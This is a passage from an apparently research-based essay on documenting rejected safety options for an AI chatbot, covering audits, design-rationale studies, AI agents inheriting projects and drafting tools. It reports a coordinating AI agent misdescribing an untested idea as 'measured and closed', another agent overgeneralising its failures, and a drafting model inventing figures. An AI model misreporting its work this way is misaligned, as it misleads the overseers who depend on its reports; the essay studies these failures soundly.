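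An auditor can learn more from a record's dates than from its text. The Alan Turing Institute's *Model Development Audit Trails* describes tamper-evident logs of dataset versions, training settings, test results and release decisions. These logs can run to terabytes and take expertise to interpret, so the auditor should start with the few dates that matter. The team accepted ADR 14 on 2 March 2026. If the log shows that the main training run began on 12 January, the team could not have added the filter in March without restarting the run. Somebody had in effect already rejected the filter, perhaps to protect the release date, and the cost comparison came later. Engineers can change the dates on their own files, so a cloud provider's record of when the run started is better evidence than the developer's log.

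The auditor should read the documents before interviewing staff, so as to know what to ask. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that outside auditors' access include staff interviews and governance records. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) lists interviews among the sources for a company's own auditors, who report to its board. The most useful person to interview is whoever argued hardest for the filter. The auditor should see that person without a manager present and ask for their account before showing them the entry. Somebody who lost the argument may remember the filter as having fewer drawbacks than it seemed to have at the time, so the auditor should also ask for messages from that period.

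The people who approved the decision need a different kind of interview. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warn that AI-generated documents can look coherent even when nobody understands them. They propose testing whether decision-makers can reason about a decision, explain it, predict its consequences, challenge it and revise it. They have written sample tests but have not yet tried them on decision-makers. For ADR 14, the auditor could ask what would happen if the filter's price halved. An approver who understood the record would answer that the decision would stay the same, because £3 million is still more than £1.2 million.

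An auditor may also want to use a language model to search thousands of messages for options that the file omits. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) gives a model a grade of zero for independence if it audits records drafted by its own model family, because the auditing and drafting models may share blind spots. It allows AI to produce evidence but requires a named human to give the final opinion. If the developer's engineers drafted ADR 14 with Claude, the auditor should use another company's model for the search.

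### What the developer's own files cannot prove

Even after all this, the auditor cannot certify that the file is complete. Zhao proves a similar point about the logs that AI agents keep of their own actions, and the same reasoning applies to design decisions. Two developers could have identical files even though one considered two alternatives and recorded both, while the other considered three and deleted every trace of the third, a cheap and effective filter. An auditor who reads only those files has to reach the same verdict on both, so certifying them as complete would be wrong for the second developer.

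Signatures and hash chains cannot reveal that an entry was never made. A hash chain gives each entry a fingerprint that depends on the entry before it, so an outsider who holds a copy of the fingerprints can detect later changes. Zhao cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into logs that the software running an agent kept about itself. A hash chain exposed none of them, while a log kept outside that software exposed all 28.

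Design records are slightly harder to verify than the logs in Zhao's proof, which assumes that the organisation may leave actions out but never invents them. A developer can invent an option to make its list look thorough, so without outside evidence, its files cannot prove that the team considered even the listed options.

Financial auditors check that recorded transactions really happened, and they also trace from outside sources into the company's books to find missing transactions. For rejected design options, the outside source might be a supplier's copy of a quote, an email to an independent tester or a cloud provider's bill. If the bill includes 500 hours of computing that match no logged experiment, the team may have run a trial without recording it. But a developer that owns its data centres has no such bill, and an idea raised and dropped in a meeting may leave no outside trace.

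AI agents could make some rejected ideas easier to find. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks companies that build agents to log their reasoning, including the plans they reject. If agents do much of the development work, their logs would record some rejected options as they arose, before anyone had a motive to tidy them up. But the developer would usually control those logs, so an auditor could not use them to prove that nothing was missing.

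Zhao allows an auditor three verdicts: the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it, or leaves it undecidable. Applied to ADR 14, they might come out like this:

| Claim | Verdict the auditor could reach |
|---|---|
| The developer had priced the filter before training began | Supported, if the supplier's copy of the quote is older than the cloud provider's record of the run |
| The team rejected the filter because of its cost | Contradicted, if minutes show that it had already rejected the filter to save time; otherwise probably undecidable |
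| ADR 14 lists every safer option that the team considered | Contradicted by one genuine email about another option, but never supported by the developer's files alone |

Auditors could verify more with better access. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit, which differ in how far the auditor relies on the company's word. An auditor could rule out serious deception only at the highest level, and Brundage and colleagues judge the top two levels not yet feasible. Until then, an auditor who finds no hidden options should report which outside sources they searched and which missing record would have shown whether any options were hidden, and should not describe the file as complete.

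## Measuring whether records help those who inherit a system

A record can pass an audit without helping the engineer who inherits the system. Researchers have seldom tested whether such records help. *Design rationale*, a 2008 review of the field, found that many rationale research projects, perhaps most, had received little or no empirical evaluation. Most existing experiments compare readers who have a full rationale with readers who have none. If the first group does better, the comparison cannot show whether the rejected options helped or only the reasons for the chosen design did.

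### What people ask about a system they did not build

Ko, DeLine and Venolia (2007) watched 17 developers at Microsoft and noted what they needed to know. Developers often had to put off finding out why somebody had written code in a particular way, because the only colleague who knew was unavailable. LaToza and Myers (2010) asked professional developers which questions about code they found hard to answer. These included why the code was done this way and why it wasn't done another way.

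Only the question about "some other way" concerns a rejected option, and the developer who asks it already has an alternative in mind. The developer can find the answer in a file of rejected options only if the file includes that alternative. ADR 14, for example, would not help an engineer who asks about the smaller filter.

The same need exists outside software. Stefik and co-authors interviewed and observed people who design heating and air-conditioning systems or use the design documents. Users frequently opened the documents to find out why a decision was made, but the reasons were often missing.

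Sutcliffe and Ryan's *Assessing the usability and efficiency of Design Rationale* describes a 1996 test by Karsenty of how far a written rationale meets this need. Designers reusing an earlier mechanical engineering design received documents that described it and gave the reasons for it. The documents answered 41% of the designers' questions, including some about the reasons for decisions and the possible choices. The unanswered questions included some about how the device carried out its functions.

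The 41% combines both kinds of answer, so it gives no separate figure for rejected options. It also measures whether designers found answers, not whether they made better decisions. Still, it is a reason not to expect too much of the file. Someone who inherits the chatbot will also need ordinary documentation of how the classifier works, which even a perfect account of the filter will not provide.

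### Experiments with and without a rationale

An experiment published in 2000 tested whether people were better at working out how to change a system when they had a document, written after the fact, explaining the reasons for its architecture. Seventeen people from industry and universities planned realistic changes to two complex embedded systems (computers built into other equipment). Those with the document were significantly faster and more accurate on one system, but the results for the other were inconclusive. The document explained the architecture as a whole, so the experiment could not show whether any rejected options in it mattered.

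The strongest result comes from *Documenting Design Decision Rationale to Improve Individual and Team Design Decision Making* (Falessi, Cantone and Becker, 2006). Fifty master's students took over an imaginary hospital management system whose requirements had changed and whose designers had left. Each student revisited two decisions. For one, they saw only what the designers had chosen. For the other, they also saw the designers' goals, the importance of each goal, the alternatives, and a score for how well each alternative met each goal. Teams of five then reviewed their members' decisions together.

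| | With the rationale | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions, individuals | 86% | 64% |
| Correct decisions, teams | 67% | 11% |
| Average time, individuals | 11 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Average time, teams | 17 minutes | 19 minutes |

The differences in correctness were statistically significant, but the differences in time were not. The team result looks very large, but it comes from very few teams. The researchers dropped one of the ten teams because its members had rounded their times, so the percentages correspond to six correct results out of nine compared with one out of nine.

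There was also no independent answer key. The researchers counted the most popular answer as correct after checking that it was also the one they thought most useful. The scores probably led students towards that answer, since a student could raise the importance of a goal that had changed and see which alternative then scored highest. A prose record like ADR 14 gives less of this help.

Knowing the alternatives must have helped with this task, because a student who found that the old choice no longer suited the hospital had to pick something else. However, no group received the reasons for the choice without the alternatives, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from each. It does suggest that such records take little time to write and update. In a training session, students took an average of 17 minutes to write one and three minutes to update it after the requirements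 changed.

### Which parts of a record readers want

Two years later, Falessi, Cantone and Kruchten (2008), in *Value-Based Design Decision Rationale Documentation*, asked which parts of a rationale people use. Fifty master's students each carried out five tasks with records of past decisions, such as checking whether new requirements conflicted with an old choice. The records used 13 of the fields in Tyree and Akerman's template. After each task, the students rated every field as useless, optional or required. These are some of the averages over the five tasks:

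| Field | Rated "required" |
|---|---|
| Issue | 91% |
| Decision | 79% |
| Related requirements | 74% |
| Positions (the alternatives considered) | 72% |
| Argument for the choice | 67% |
| Status | 25% |
| Implications | 21% |

Of the studies of human readers here, this one comes closest to measuring the value of rejected options separately. The students rated the alternatives about as highly as the argument for the chosen option, and the rating did not vary significantly between tasks. Nygard's template omits alternatives but includes status and consequences, which these students seldom needed.

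However, the ratings are opinions, and the researchers did not test whether removing the alternatives from some records made the students' work worse. Tyree and Akerman's template also has no separate field for why each option was rejected, so the 72% is stronger evidence for listing the options than for explaining each rejection.

*The value of design rationale information* (Falessi, Briand and colleagues, 2013) reported two experiments with a total of 75 master's students. It found that keeping only the items readers required at least half the time would cut a full rationale roughly in half. Based on the 2008 ratings, the shorter version would still include the alternatives.

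### Open-source projects that use ADRs

All these experiments lasted hours, whereas real projects last years. *Architecture Decision Records* (De Santana Junior, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026), presented at the International Conference on Software Architecture, studied real projects in 921 repositories on GitHub, a site where developers share code. The repositories contained 5,800 ADRs. The study compared features of the ADRs, such as length and frequency of updates, with measures of project quality, including code smells (signs of poorly structured code) and the time developers took to resolve issues. The correlations were mostly small.

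A correlation of any size here would not show whether ADRs help. A well-run team may write ADRs and also fix bugs quickly, which would make ADRs look better than they are. Another team may start writing them because its code is a mess, which would make ADRs look worse than they are. The two effects could also cancel out.

There may also have been little effect to find. Buchgeher, Schöberl and colleagues found in *Using Architecture Decision Records in Open Source Projects* that about half of the repositories that use ADRs contain only one to five. A few records are unlikely to change how quickly a whole project resolves its issues, even if one of them saves somebody a month of work.

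De Santana Junior and colleagues also found that about 63% of the ADRs began with the status "accepted" or an equivalent. They conclude that these teams bypassed the deliberation that ADRs are meant to capture. That may be true of many teams, but an ADR would also begin as "accepted" if a team debated the draft in a pull request and merged it once everyone agreed.

Researchers could learn more from these repositories by comparing how projects changed after adopting ADRs with how similar projects without ADRs changed over the same period. They could also separate the ADRs that give reasons for rejecting alternatives from those that don't, so that the results concern rejected options. A language model could do most of that sorting in a day. The results would still be weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

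### AI agents as successors

AI agents are easier to study than engineers because researchers can give the same task to many fresh copies of an agent and vary only the decision record. Barba calls this record the most valuable file for agents in a research repository, but this is a recommendation, not an experimental result.

A rejected option that suits an agent's habits may come up again every time a new agent starts work. In *Precedent or Intent?* (2026), four models faced six kinds of coding choice in which the alternatives worked equally well. When the existing code contained no relevant example, they almost always made the same choice.

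The existing code can override those habits. When choosing how a program should select which function to run, the models nearly always used their preferred pattern, but they never used it once the surrounding code used another. An agent may therefore keep the adopted design even without a record if the code makes that design obvious. The pathogen filter is a harder case because the code contains no sign that anyone considered it.

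The most direct evidence about repetition comes from an automated physics laboratory described in *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026). Agents proposed research questions to a principal investigator, who rejected 75 proposals over about 30 hours. A few recurring ideas accounted for 52 of the 56 proposals that the agents had written from scratch. The agent managing the process then listed those ideas in the instructions and told the proposers to avoid them. The next nine new proposals covered seven directions that nobody had suggested before.

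This is good evidence that agents can use a list of rejections to stop repeating themselves. But the laboratory did not run a comparison group without the list, and the agents were told to avoid the listed ideas, which is a stronger prompt than finding them in a file.

Wang (2026), in *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch*, compared agents with and without records of earlier failures. When an agent failed at a scientific coding task, a separate agent wrote a short record of what had gone wrong. A fresh agent then tried the task again and had to say whether it accepted or rejected the record's advice, and why. The pass rate rose from 31.6% to 36.8% with the record, but did not improve with a second attempt without it.

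The percentages fit a set of 38 tasks, in which case the record would have helped with two. Wang also condensed three failed attempts into one record. Agents with that record passed 47.4% of the tasks, while agents that saw the raw output of their failures passed 44.7%, which would be a difference of one task. The condensed record was 28% shorter, which is a more convincing benefit.

Another of Wang's experiments comes closer to isolating rejected options. Agents first built up 58 records from simulations of waves, 15 about methods that worked and 43 about methods that failed. New agents then tackled three unsolved questions about a related system:

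| Records the agents received | Questions solved |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 3 |
| Successes only | 1 of 3 |
| Failures only | 3 of 3 |
| Both | 3 of 3 |

On a different wave system, agents with the old records solved two of four tasks, and agents without them solved none. Wang suggests that a method that works on one problem can fail on the next, and that agents can learn from a record of failures where this happens.

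The result is promising, but there were almost three times as many failure records as success records, so the agents may have benefited from having more to read. Each failure record also included a recommended alternative, which a bare list of rejected options would lack. Wang counted solved tasks but did not count repeated mistakes. All the failures came from attempts, so the experiment provides little evidence about options like the filter, which the chatbot team rejected without trying it.

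Records can also change how much of a repository an agent explores. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) tested agents with different kinds of memory of their own earlier code. A short description of the available functions helped them reuse that code, but the full source did not. Agents with the short description opened 13.5 files per turn, compared with 27.7 for agents with no memory, and reused less of the code that was already in the repository. The memory covered existing code, not rejected designs, but a similar drop in exploration could make an outdated rejection dangerous, because an agent that trusts the record is less likely to find evidence against it.

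### When an old rejection is wrong

In *From Experiments to Decisions*, Cheng (2026) traced how agents reused earlier results in a competition to write very small programs that transform coloured grids. In one task, a program had to fill a grid with its most common colour. An agent had dismissed adding a single stored number, reasoning that the number could only scale the program's outputs.

That reasoning holds in exact arithmetic, but the computer rounds extremely small values to zero, so scaling the outputs can change which ones become zero. A later program with one such number passed all 265 stored tests, but passed none when Cheng ran it with more precise arithmetic. The program also broke another limit of the earlier search, so Cheng does not claim that the dismissal alone had blocked it. The dismissal was still too broad, since nobody had tested whether scaling made a difference on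 the computer.

Cheng also examined 97 cases in which the records gave a lowest known cost and at least two failed attempts to beat it. By the deadline, agents had found a program with a lower cost in 51 of them. Two failed attempts are therefore weak evidence that no better program exists, at least in a field that advances this quickly.

Agents can also overstate the basis for a rejection when they summarise it. In another project that Cheng studied, agents dropped an idea because it was not new, before anyone had measured whether it worked. The coordinating agent reported this correctly at first, but about 51 minutes later it described every idea in the group, including this one, as "measured and closed". Cheng found no sign that the error blocked an experiment, and a later update corrected it. A similar error could change ADR 14's status from "judged on paper, not tested" to "tested and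 rejected" within an hour.

Agents can draw conclusions that are too broad even from their own failures. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes an agent that failed in its first attempts to build a detector, then argued that no such detector could exist and wrote a paper about the negative result. The researchers had required a paper, which may have encouraged this. The agent could have handed the problem to helper agents that knew nothing of the failures, but agents in the study rarely used helpers to start again. A developer could ensure a fresh start by having one agent work without the rejected-options file, and could then compare its proposals with the file.

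The physics laboratory shows why rejected ideas should stay on file and open to reconsideration. The principal investigator chose one rejected proposal as a promising start and explained what was wrong with it. New agents revised it, and the revision was accepted. A permanent ban on rejected ideas would have prevented that revision.

Reopening conditions are the obvious remedy, but the evidence that they work is anecdotal. In one of Cheng's cases, a note described one strategy as the only legal one but allowed agents to reopen the search for a genuinely new construction. A later agent found such a construction and cut the program's cost from 2,360 to 2,300, but Cheng could not establish that the agent had read that part of the note.

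### The missing trial

None of these studies tests whether knowing the rejected options helps people or agents take over an AI model. To test this, one team could build a small chatbot with a safety classifier and write decision records as it worked. The researchers should not write the records, because they would know which details the successors would need. Other teams, each with the same computing budget, would then take over the chatbot and try to reduce its dangerous answers without blocking more harmless medical questions.

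The researchers would randomly give each new team one of four files:

| File | Contents |
|---|---|
| Basic | How the chatbot works |
| Reasons | The basic file, plus why the first team chose the adopted design |
| Options | The reasons file, plus each rejected option and why it lost |
| Conditions | The options file, plus what would reopen each rejection |

Comparing the options file with the reasons file would show how much it helps to know what the first team rejected. The researchers should add further detail about the adopted design to both files until they are as long as the conditions file, so that differences in length cannot explain the results.

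They should also change some circumstances before the handover, so that following every old rejection would be a mistake. The invented chatbot's options could provide the test cases:

| Rejected or postponed option | What has changed | What a good successor does |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller classifier, which missed 9% of dangerous requests | Nothing | Leaves it alone |
| Pathogen filter, rejected at £6 million a year | The price has fallen to £600,000 | Reconsiders it |
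| Classifier that reads the chatbot's internal activity, postponed after two crashes | An engineer has fixed the fault | Tests it |

The main outcomes would be the share of the budget that teams spend on rejected options that still don't work, and how often they take up rejected options that would now work. The researchers must report these separately, because a file that led teams to retry nothing would score well on the first measure and badly on the second. They should also test each finished chatbot on fresh questions, count the ideas that were not in any file, and record how long the first team spent writing the records.

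Suppose half the teams with the reasons file would waste time on the smaller classifier, and the options file would cut that to a quarter. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about 58 teams for each file, or 232 in all. Most budgets wouldn't cover that many teams of engineers, but they could cover that many runs with AI agents. The agents should come from several developers, since copies of one model may share the same habits.

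A smaller trial with engineers should follow, because the file may be less valuable to people, who can remember earlier projects and ask former colleagues. Each team could inherit several small systems with different files, which would give the researchers more comparisons from fewer people.

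## Why records decay and what keeps them in use

A fair trial of decision records would give every new team a complete, recent file. Real successors often inherit something worse. The previous team may never have written the record, may have stopped after a few entries, may have let the entries go out of date, or may have kept good records that nobody opens. Each failure has its own signs:

| Failure | What it would look like at the chatbot developer | How to check |
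|---|---|---|
| Never written | No file explains why the training data is unfiltered | List the last ten changes to the safeguards and count those with a record |
| Abandoned | ADR 14 is the newest record, although the team has released two versions since | Compare the dates of the newest record and the newest major change |
| Out of date | ADR 14 gives the filter's price as £6 million, but suppliers now charge £600,000 | Look up the current figures |
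| Unread | An engineer spends a week pricing the filter without knowing that ADR 14 exists | Ask people who made recent changes which records they opened |

A team should find out which problem it has before it adopts a tool. For example, drafting records faster won't help if nobody reads them.

### How common the failures are

*A Survey of Architecture Design Rationale* (Tang, Ali Babar and colleagues, 2008) asked 81 experienced software designers and architects how often they considered alternative designs and how often they documented the decisions they discarded. On a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (always), 80% chose 4 or 5 for considering alternatives. For documenting discarded decisions, only 43% chose 4 or 5, and 36% chose 1 or 2.

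While 69% of the respondents often documented a design's benefits, only 36% often documented its weaknesses. This matters for safety because the best argument for a rejected safeguard is usually a weakness in the adopted design.

The survey's results date from 2005 and rely on people's own accounts. Most respondents lived in Australasia, and the researchers recruited them through industry contacts and former students. People who care about documentation were probably more likely to answer, so the true rate of recording may have been lower.

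The evidence on abandonment comes from GitHub, where Buchgeher and colleagues found that about half of the repositories with ADRs hold only one to five. They interpret this as a sign that many projects tried ADRs without definitively adopting them. *Context Matters* (2026) goes further and infers a high rate of abandonment after a pilot phase. The count alone cannot establish that, because a small project may have made only three important decisions, and a project that adopted ADRs last month would also have few.

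According to *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* (2026), Buchgeher's team searched for Markdown files that contained the word "decision" and had certain words in their file paths, then checked the results by hand. This search would miss teams that keep their decisions in a wiki. Most of the repositories use Nygard's template, which has no field for alternatives, so even a project that keeps writing ADRs may leave out the options it rejected.

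*Architecture Decision Records in Practice* (Ahmeti, Linder and colleagues, 2024) followed the adoption of ADRs more closely. Over three months, the researchers introduced the format to two teams at a Swedish engineering and consulting company. The teams maintained a system for the company's 19,000 employees and had relied on colleagues' memories and on notes scattered across several tools. At a workshop, staff asked for a section on the options they had considered and why they had discarded them. The paper's simplified sample record includes that section but has only a dash under the heading.

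The teams liked the new records. Team members' average agreement that they had clear guidelines rose from 2 to 2.9 on a four-point scale, and satisfaction with the documentation rose from 2.5 to 3.1. Seven of the nine people in the final survey had used the records. But only six people answered the first survey, and the researchers were there to encourage the teams. Three months was too short to learn whether the records helped new staff or whether the teams would still write them a year later. An earlier summary, *Exploring the Adoption and Effectiveness of Architecture Decision Records* (Ahmeti, Linder and Wohlrab, 2023), warned that the practice would need sustained effort.

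The study also shows how a good record can go unread. Developers preferred to keep each record beside the code it concerned, but they did not always realise that a decision about one part of the system affected others. Colleagues working on the affected parts would have had no reason to look for the record there.

### The writer pays and somebody else gains

The most common reason Tang's respondents gave for not documenting rationale was a lack of time or budget (61%), followed by a lack of standards (42%). Few thought it was useless (10%) or were unaware of the need for it (5%). A few gave other reasons, such as a fear of setting off a long cycle of design reviews. Legal worries, deliberate evasion and notations that interrupt their work also discourage people, but the lack of time would remain even without these obstacles.

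Suppose a record takes one hour to write and maintain, and saves eight hours for a colleague who needs it:

```
Expected saving   = chance of use × 8 hours
Break-even chance = 1 hour ÷ 8 hours = 12.5%
```

If a record has a 20% chance of being used, the company saves an average of 1.6 hours for each hour spent writing it. But if the writer has only a 2% chance of being the person who needs it, that hour saves the writer an average of about ten minutes.

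Grudin (1988), in *Why CSCW Applications Fail*, described group software that benefited some people but made extra work for others. One program scheduled meetings by searching everyone's electronic calendar. The manager who called the meeting benefited, but subordinates had to maintain calendars they would not otherwise have used, so many did not. Grudin also argued that managers approve such tools because they easily see the benefit to people like themselves and tend to underestimate the work for everyone else. The argument fits design rationale well, though Grudin was not writing about it. A head of safety who orders engineers to write decision records would expect to read them but would write few of them.

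A safety record is worth more than the hours it saves. If the filter's price fell to £600,000 a year, it would prevent £1.2 million of expected harm a year, so each year without it would mean a net loss of £600,000. A 1% chance that ADR 14 leads somebody to reconsider the filter a year earlier would be worth £6,000, far more than an hour of an engineer's time. However, most of this benefit would go to potential victims, and the record's writer has even less contact with them than with future colleagues.

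### Why AI projects have it worse

AI developers may replace a model within months, which leaves less time for anybody to use its records. If the chance that somebody will need a record is 2% a month, the chance over two years is 38%, so the record is worth writing. Over four months the chance is only 8%, which is below the break-even point. Teams should therefore carry records forward to the next version. For example, ADR 14 applies to version 3 of the chatbot, so when the team starts version 4, somebody should confirm the decision, replace it or retire it.

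Staff turnover makes records more valuable to the company, because a departing engineer's replacement will have nobody to ask about past decisions. The records are less valuable to the people who write them, since an engineer who plans to leave in six months will probably never reread them. Departing staff should therefore spend part of their notice period checking the records of decisions they took part in. Managers have to set aside time for this, because departing engineers have almost nothing to gain from it.

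Documenting every small experiment can take more time than it saves. If the chatbot team spent an hour documenting each of its 240 classifier runs, and each record had a 1% chance of saving somebody eight hours, the team would spend 240 hours to save about 19. Grouping failed runs by idea, as the team did, takes less time and still preserves the main reasons for rejection.

AI agents, by contrast, could help keep records in use. Participants in the focus group behind *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* said that ADRs now serve as a memory for agents between sessions. If an agent reads the relevant records every time it starts work, they are almost certain to be used. But a stale record also becomes more harmful, because the agent may repeatedly act on the same outdated reason.

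### How the Nimrod safety case became paperwork

A safety case can fail even while people are busy writing it. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The British government asked a lawyer, Charles Haddon-Cave, to investigate. Haddon-Cave (2009) reported in *The Nimrod Review* that BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team had drawn up the aircraft's safety case, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

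The people assessing the RAF Nimrod's safety were supposed to look for unnoticed dangers in the old aircraft. News Sniffer's *RAF Nimrod air crash investigation delivers devastating verdict* reports that they missed the fire risks from air-to-air refuelling and from the position of a pipe, a design fault dating from 1969. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* adds that design flaws from 1979 and 1989 were also crucial, and that earlier incidents should have been a warning.

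Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who already believed the aircraft was safe had little reason to search for evidence against it, and the work became "essentially a paperwork and 'tick-box' exercise", as quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. The ministry, the safety case's intended reader, had contracted the work out to BAE Systems and simply accepted the result, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*.

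Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the risks and prevented the loss. He had the benefit of hindsight, since the investigators already knew to look for a cause of fire. Still, the faults had been in the aircraft for decades, and the safety case was meant to find them.

A chatbot developer could easily make the same assumption. If the risk of serious misuse is 1 in 1,000 a year, the estimate in ADR 14, the chance of 30 years without an event is 97%. If the risk is really 1 in 200, the level at which the filter becomes worth its price on a plain comparison, the chance is still 86%. Years without an incident are therefore almost no help in deciding which estimate is right, so a note beside ADR 14 reading "no incidents, decision unchanged" does not count as a review.

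### Keeping records beside the code

Many specialised tools for recording decisions have fallen out of use. Avgeriou (2017) sorted them into three generations and marked only a few as still in use. The obstacles to their use included poor integration with developers' other tools and separation from the design process.

An ADR avoids much of this because it sits beside the code. When an engineer proposes a change to the classifier, a reviewer can refuse to approve it until the engineer adds or replaces the relevant record. Writing the record therefore helps the engineer get the change approved, which fits Grudin's recommendation that everyone who does extra work should benefit directly. One of Ahmeti's developers liked another immediate benefit, being able to write a decision down and stop trying to remember it.

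There is some evidence that teams can keep up the practice. A team at IBM kept ADRs close to its code for nearly two years while building services for Watson Discovery, according to an experience report from the Agile Alliance. The team found ADRs easy to use but said that using them well took practice. This is one team's account of its own success, and teams that abandon ADRs rarely publish reports about it. Buchgeher and colleagues found that where projects used ADRs more systematically, two or more people wrote them over a longer period. Sharing the work may help a team keep writing records, or large, stable projects may simply have more people to write them.

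Superseding old records instead of editing them preserves what the team once believed, but it depends on somebody noticing that the decision has changed. Until then, ADR 14 keeps the status "accepted" and looks like a record that is still correct. Even a superseded record can mislead an agent that finds it through a keyword search, so it should link to its replacement at the top.

Deciding where to keep a record is harder for an AI system than for a single program. ADR 14 concerns the training data, the refusal training and the classifier, which three teams may keep in three repositories. Ahmeti's participants suggested standard tags for searching records across every tool, and the researchers describe keeping each record locally while automatically publishing a copy on a central page. Both ideas are sensible, but the study did not test them.

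Software might also detect some outdated records. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* examines whether language models can find code that conflicts with a recorded decision. A conflict could mean that the code is wrong or the record is outdated, so a person would have to decide which. Such a check would not detect a fall in the filter's price, because the price is not in the code.

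### Conditions that trigger a review

The reopening conditions in ADR 14 are useless if nobody looks up the filter's price and the level of risk. A calendar reminder is easy to dismiss, so the developer should attach the check to a step the team cannot skip. For example, the software that starts a training run could wait until a named person has entered the latest filter quote and risk estimate, with the date of each. Entering these figures takes more thought than ticking a box marked "reviewed".

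Too many of these checks would defeat their purpose. The researchers who ran the software architecture focus group use the term "fly-by approval" for when AI agents ask for confirmation so often that people agree without thinking, much as they dismiss cookie notices. This was their interpretation of a discussion among 22 people, not something they measured, but most computer users will recognise the behaviour. If a developer had 60 records and spent ten minutes on each, the checks would delay every training run by ten hours, whereas checking three records would take half an hour. The developer should therefore reserve the checks for decisions like the filter, where it turned down a safer option.

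Reopening conditions also cover only the changes the writer foresaw. If another laboratory invented a safeguard that nobody on the chatbot team had considered, neither condition in ADR 14 would prompt a review. Someone would therefore need to read new safety research before each training run and check it for options missing from the record.

### Putting rejected options into commit messages

Most decisions are too small for an ADR, but nearly all end in a commit, a saved change to the code with a short message attached. *Lore* (Stetsenko, 2026) proposes using that message to record the reasons for the decision. Git, the standard program for tracking changes to code, already lets developers add labelled lines called trailers to the end of a message. *Lore* defines trailers for constraints, rejected alternatives, confidence, instructions to later developers, and what the commit's author did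 and did not test.

A Lore message for the chatbot's classifier might look like this:

```
Screen messages for requests about making pathogens

Constraint: Block no more than 1% of harmless medical questions
Rejected: Smaller classifier | missed 9% of dangerous requests
Rejected: Train only on AI-written examples | blocked 6% of harmless medical questions
Confidence: medium
Not-tested: Messages that mix several languages
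```

Before an agent edits a file, it can run a command that collects all the trailers from that file's history. Another command lists constraints that may be out of date. An agent that has just written the code can also draft the commit message while the reasons are still in its context, so the human only has to review it.

Stetsenko argues that a commit message cannot become inconsistent with the code because Git binds the two permanently. This is true of the code at the time of the commit, but the reasons in the message often depend on facts outside the code, which can change. If a better training method made the smaller classifier accurate, the message would still contain the old 9% figure. Without rewriting the project's history, the team could only add a new commit and hope that readers found both.

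Lore also works poorly for options that never reached the code. Nobody wrote code for the pathogen filter, so its rejection has no commit of its own. The team could mention the filter in the commit that added the classifier, but an engineer working on the training data would probably not look there. Stetsenko concedes that ADRs are better for decisions that affect many parts of a system.

Nobody has yet measured whether Lore works. Stetsenko proposes comparing two teams on the same project for six months and counting, among other things, how often agents suggest already-rejected approaches. That is the right thing to count, but with only two teams, a difference could reflect who was on each team.

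### Drafting records from meetings

Teams often discuss alternatives aloud and never write them down. *GADR* (da Silva and Gama, 2026) describes a system that turns meeting transcripts into draft ADRs. A language model picks out possible decisions. A second step checks the list for duplicates, omissions and remarks that were not decisions, and sends it back for revision. The system then adds background from the web and a library of other projects' ADRs, and writes each draft with a section for the options considered.

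Da Silva and Gama tested it on five meetings, four held by student teams and one by senior researchers. Four experienced architects read the transcripts and listed 23 decisions. The system's 17 drafts covered about 18 of them, or 78%. Fifteen participants rated the drafts of their own teams' decisions and agreed with the extracted decision in 52 of 55 ratings. The system also found some decisions that the transcripts supported but the architects had missed.

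The errors are more troubling for rejected options than these figures show. The system sometimes recorded tentative talk as a settled decision. One participant pointed out that the team had discussed a Python script only as a possibility. The system also listed Amazon's Lambda service as a rejected alternative, though the group had not decided. If somebody at the chatbot developer said, "Maybe we can live without the filter for now," the system could make a similar error and record a postponed option as a rejected one. The study did not score rejected options separately, so the 78% does not measure how reliably the system captures them.

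The system also invented context. In a draft for an online game, it wrote that the network had to support 500 simultaneous connections and more than 5,000 daily users. Nobody had said this in the meeting, and the numbers came from an unrelated project's ADR in the system's library. A made-up figure for the filter's drawbacks or benefits would be worse, since the decision depends on those numbers. For safety decisions, a developer should turn off outside sources or keep material from them in a separate section.

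If checking a draft takes 15 minutes instead of the hour it takes to write and maintain a record, the break-even chance of use falls from 12.5% to about 3%, and many more decisions become worth recording. But da Silva and Gama found that the drafts were wordier than those from simpler prompts and took more effort to review. Grudin described a similar trade-off with voice messages, which are quicker to speak than to type but slower to hear than to read. Quick drafting could likewise move work from the writer to every reader, so the reviewer should shorten the draft as well as correct it.

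### Logging the choices a model makes

When a developer asks a model for code, the request usually leaves many details open, and the model fills them in without mentioning it. *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) gives the example of a request for a login system that did not specify how to store passwords. The model used MD5, an old method that is no longer secure, and the code would have passed ordinary tests.

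AssumptionMiner uses a language model to compare the request with the finished code, list every choice the request did not require, and name realistic alternatives. It links each choice to the lines of code it affects. If a developer selects another option, the system rewrites those lines.

Wu tested the method on 180 programming tasks with 676 known assumptions. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of the assumptions a method finds with the share of its reports that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

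| Method | Finds the right kind of choice | Finds the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comments in the code | 0.225 | 0.079 |
| Best single open model | 0.774 | 0.654 |
| Two open models combined | 0.816 | 0.662 |
| GPT-4o | 0.884 | 0.806 |

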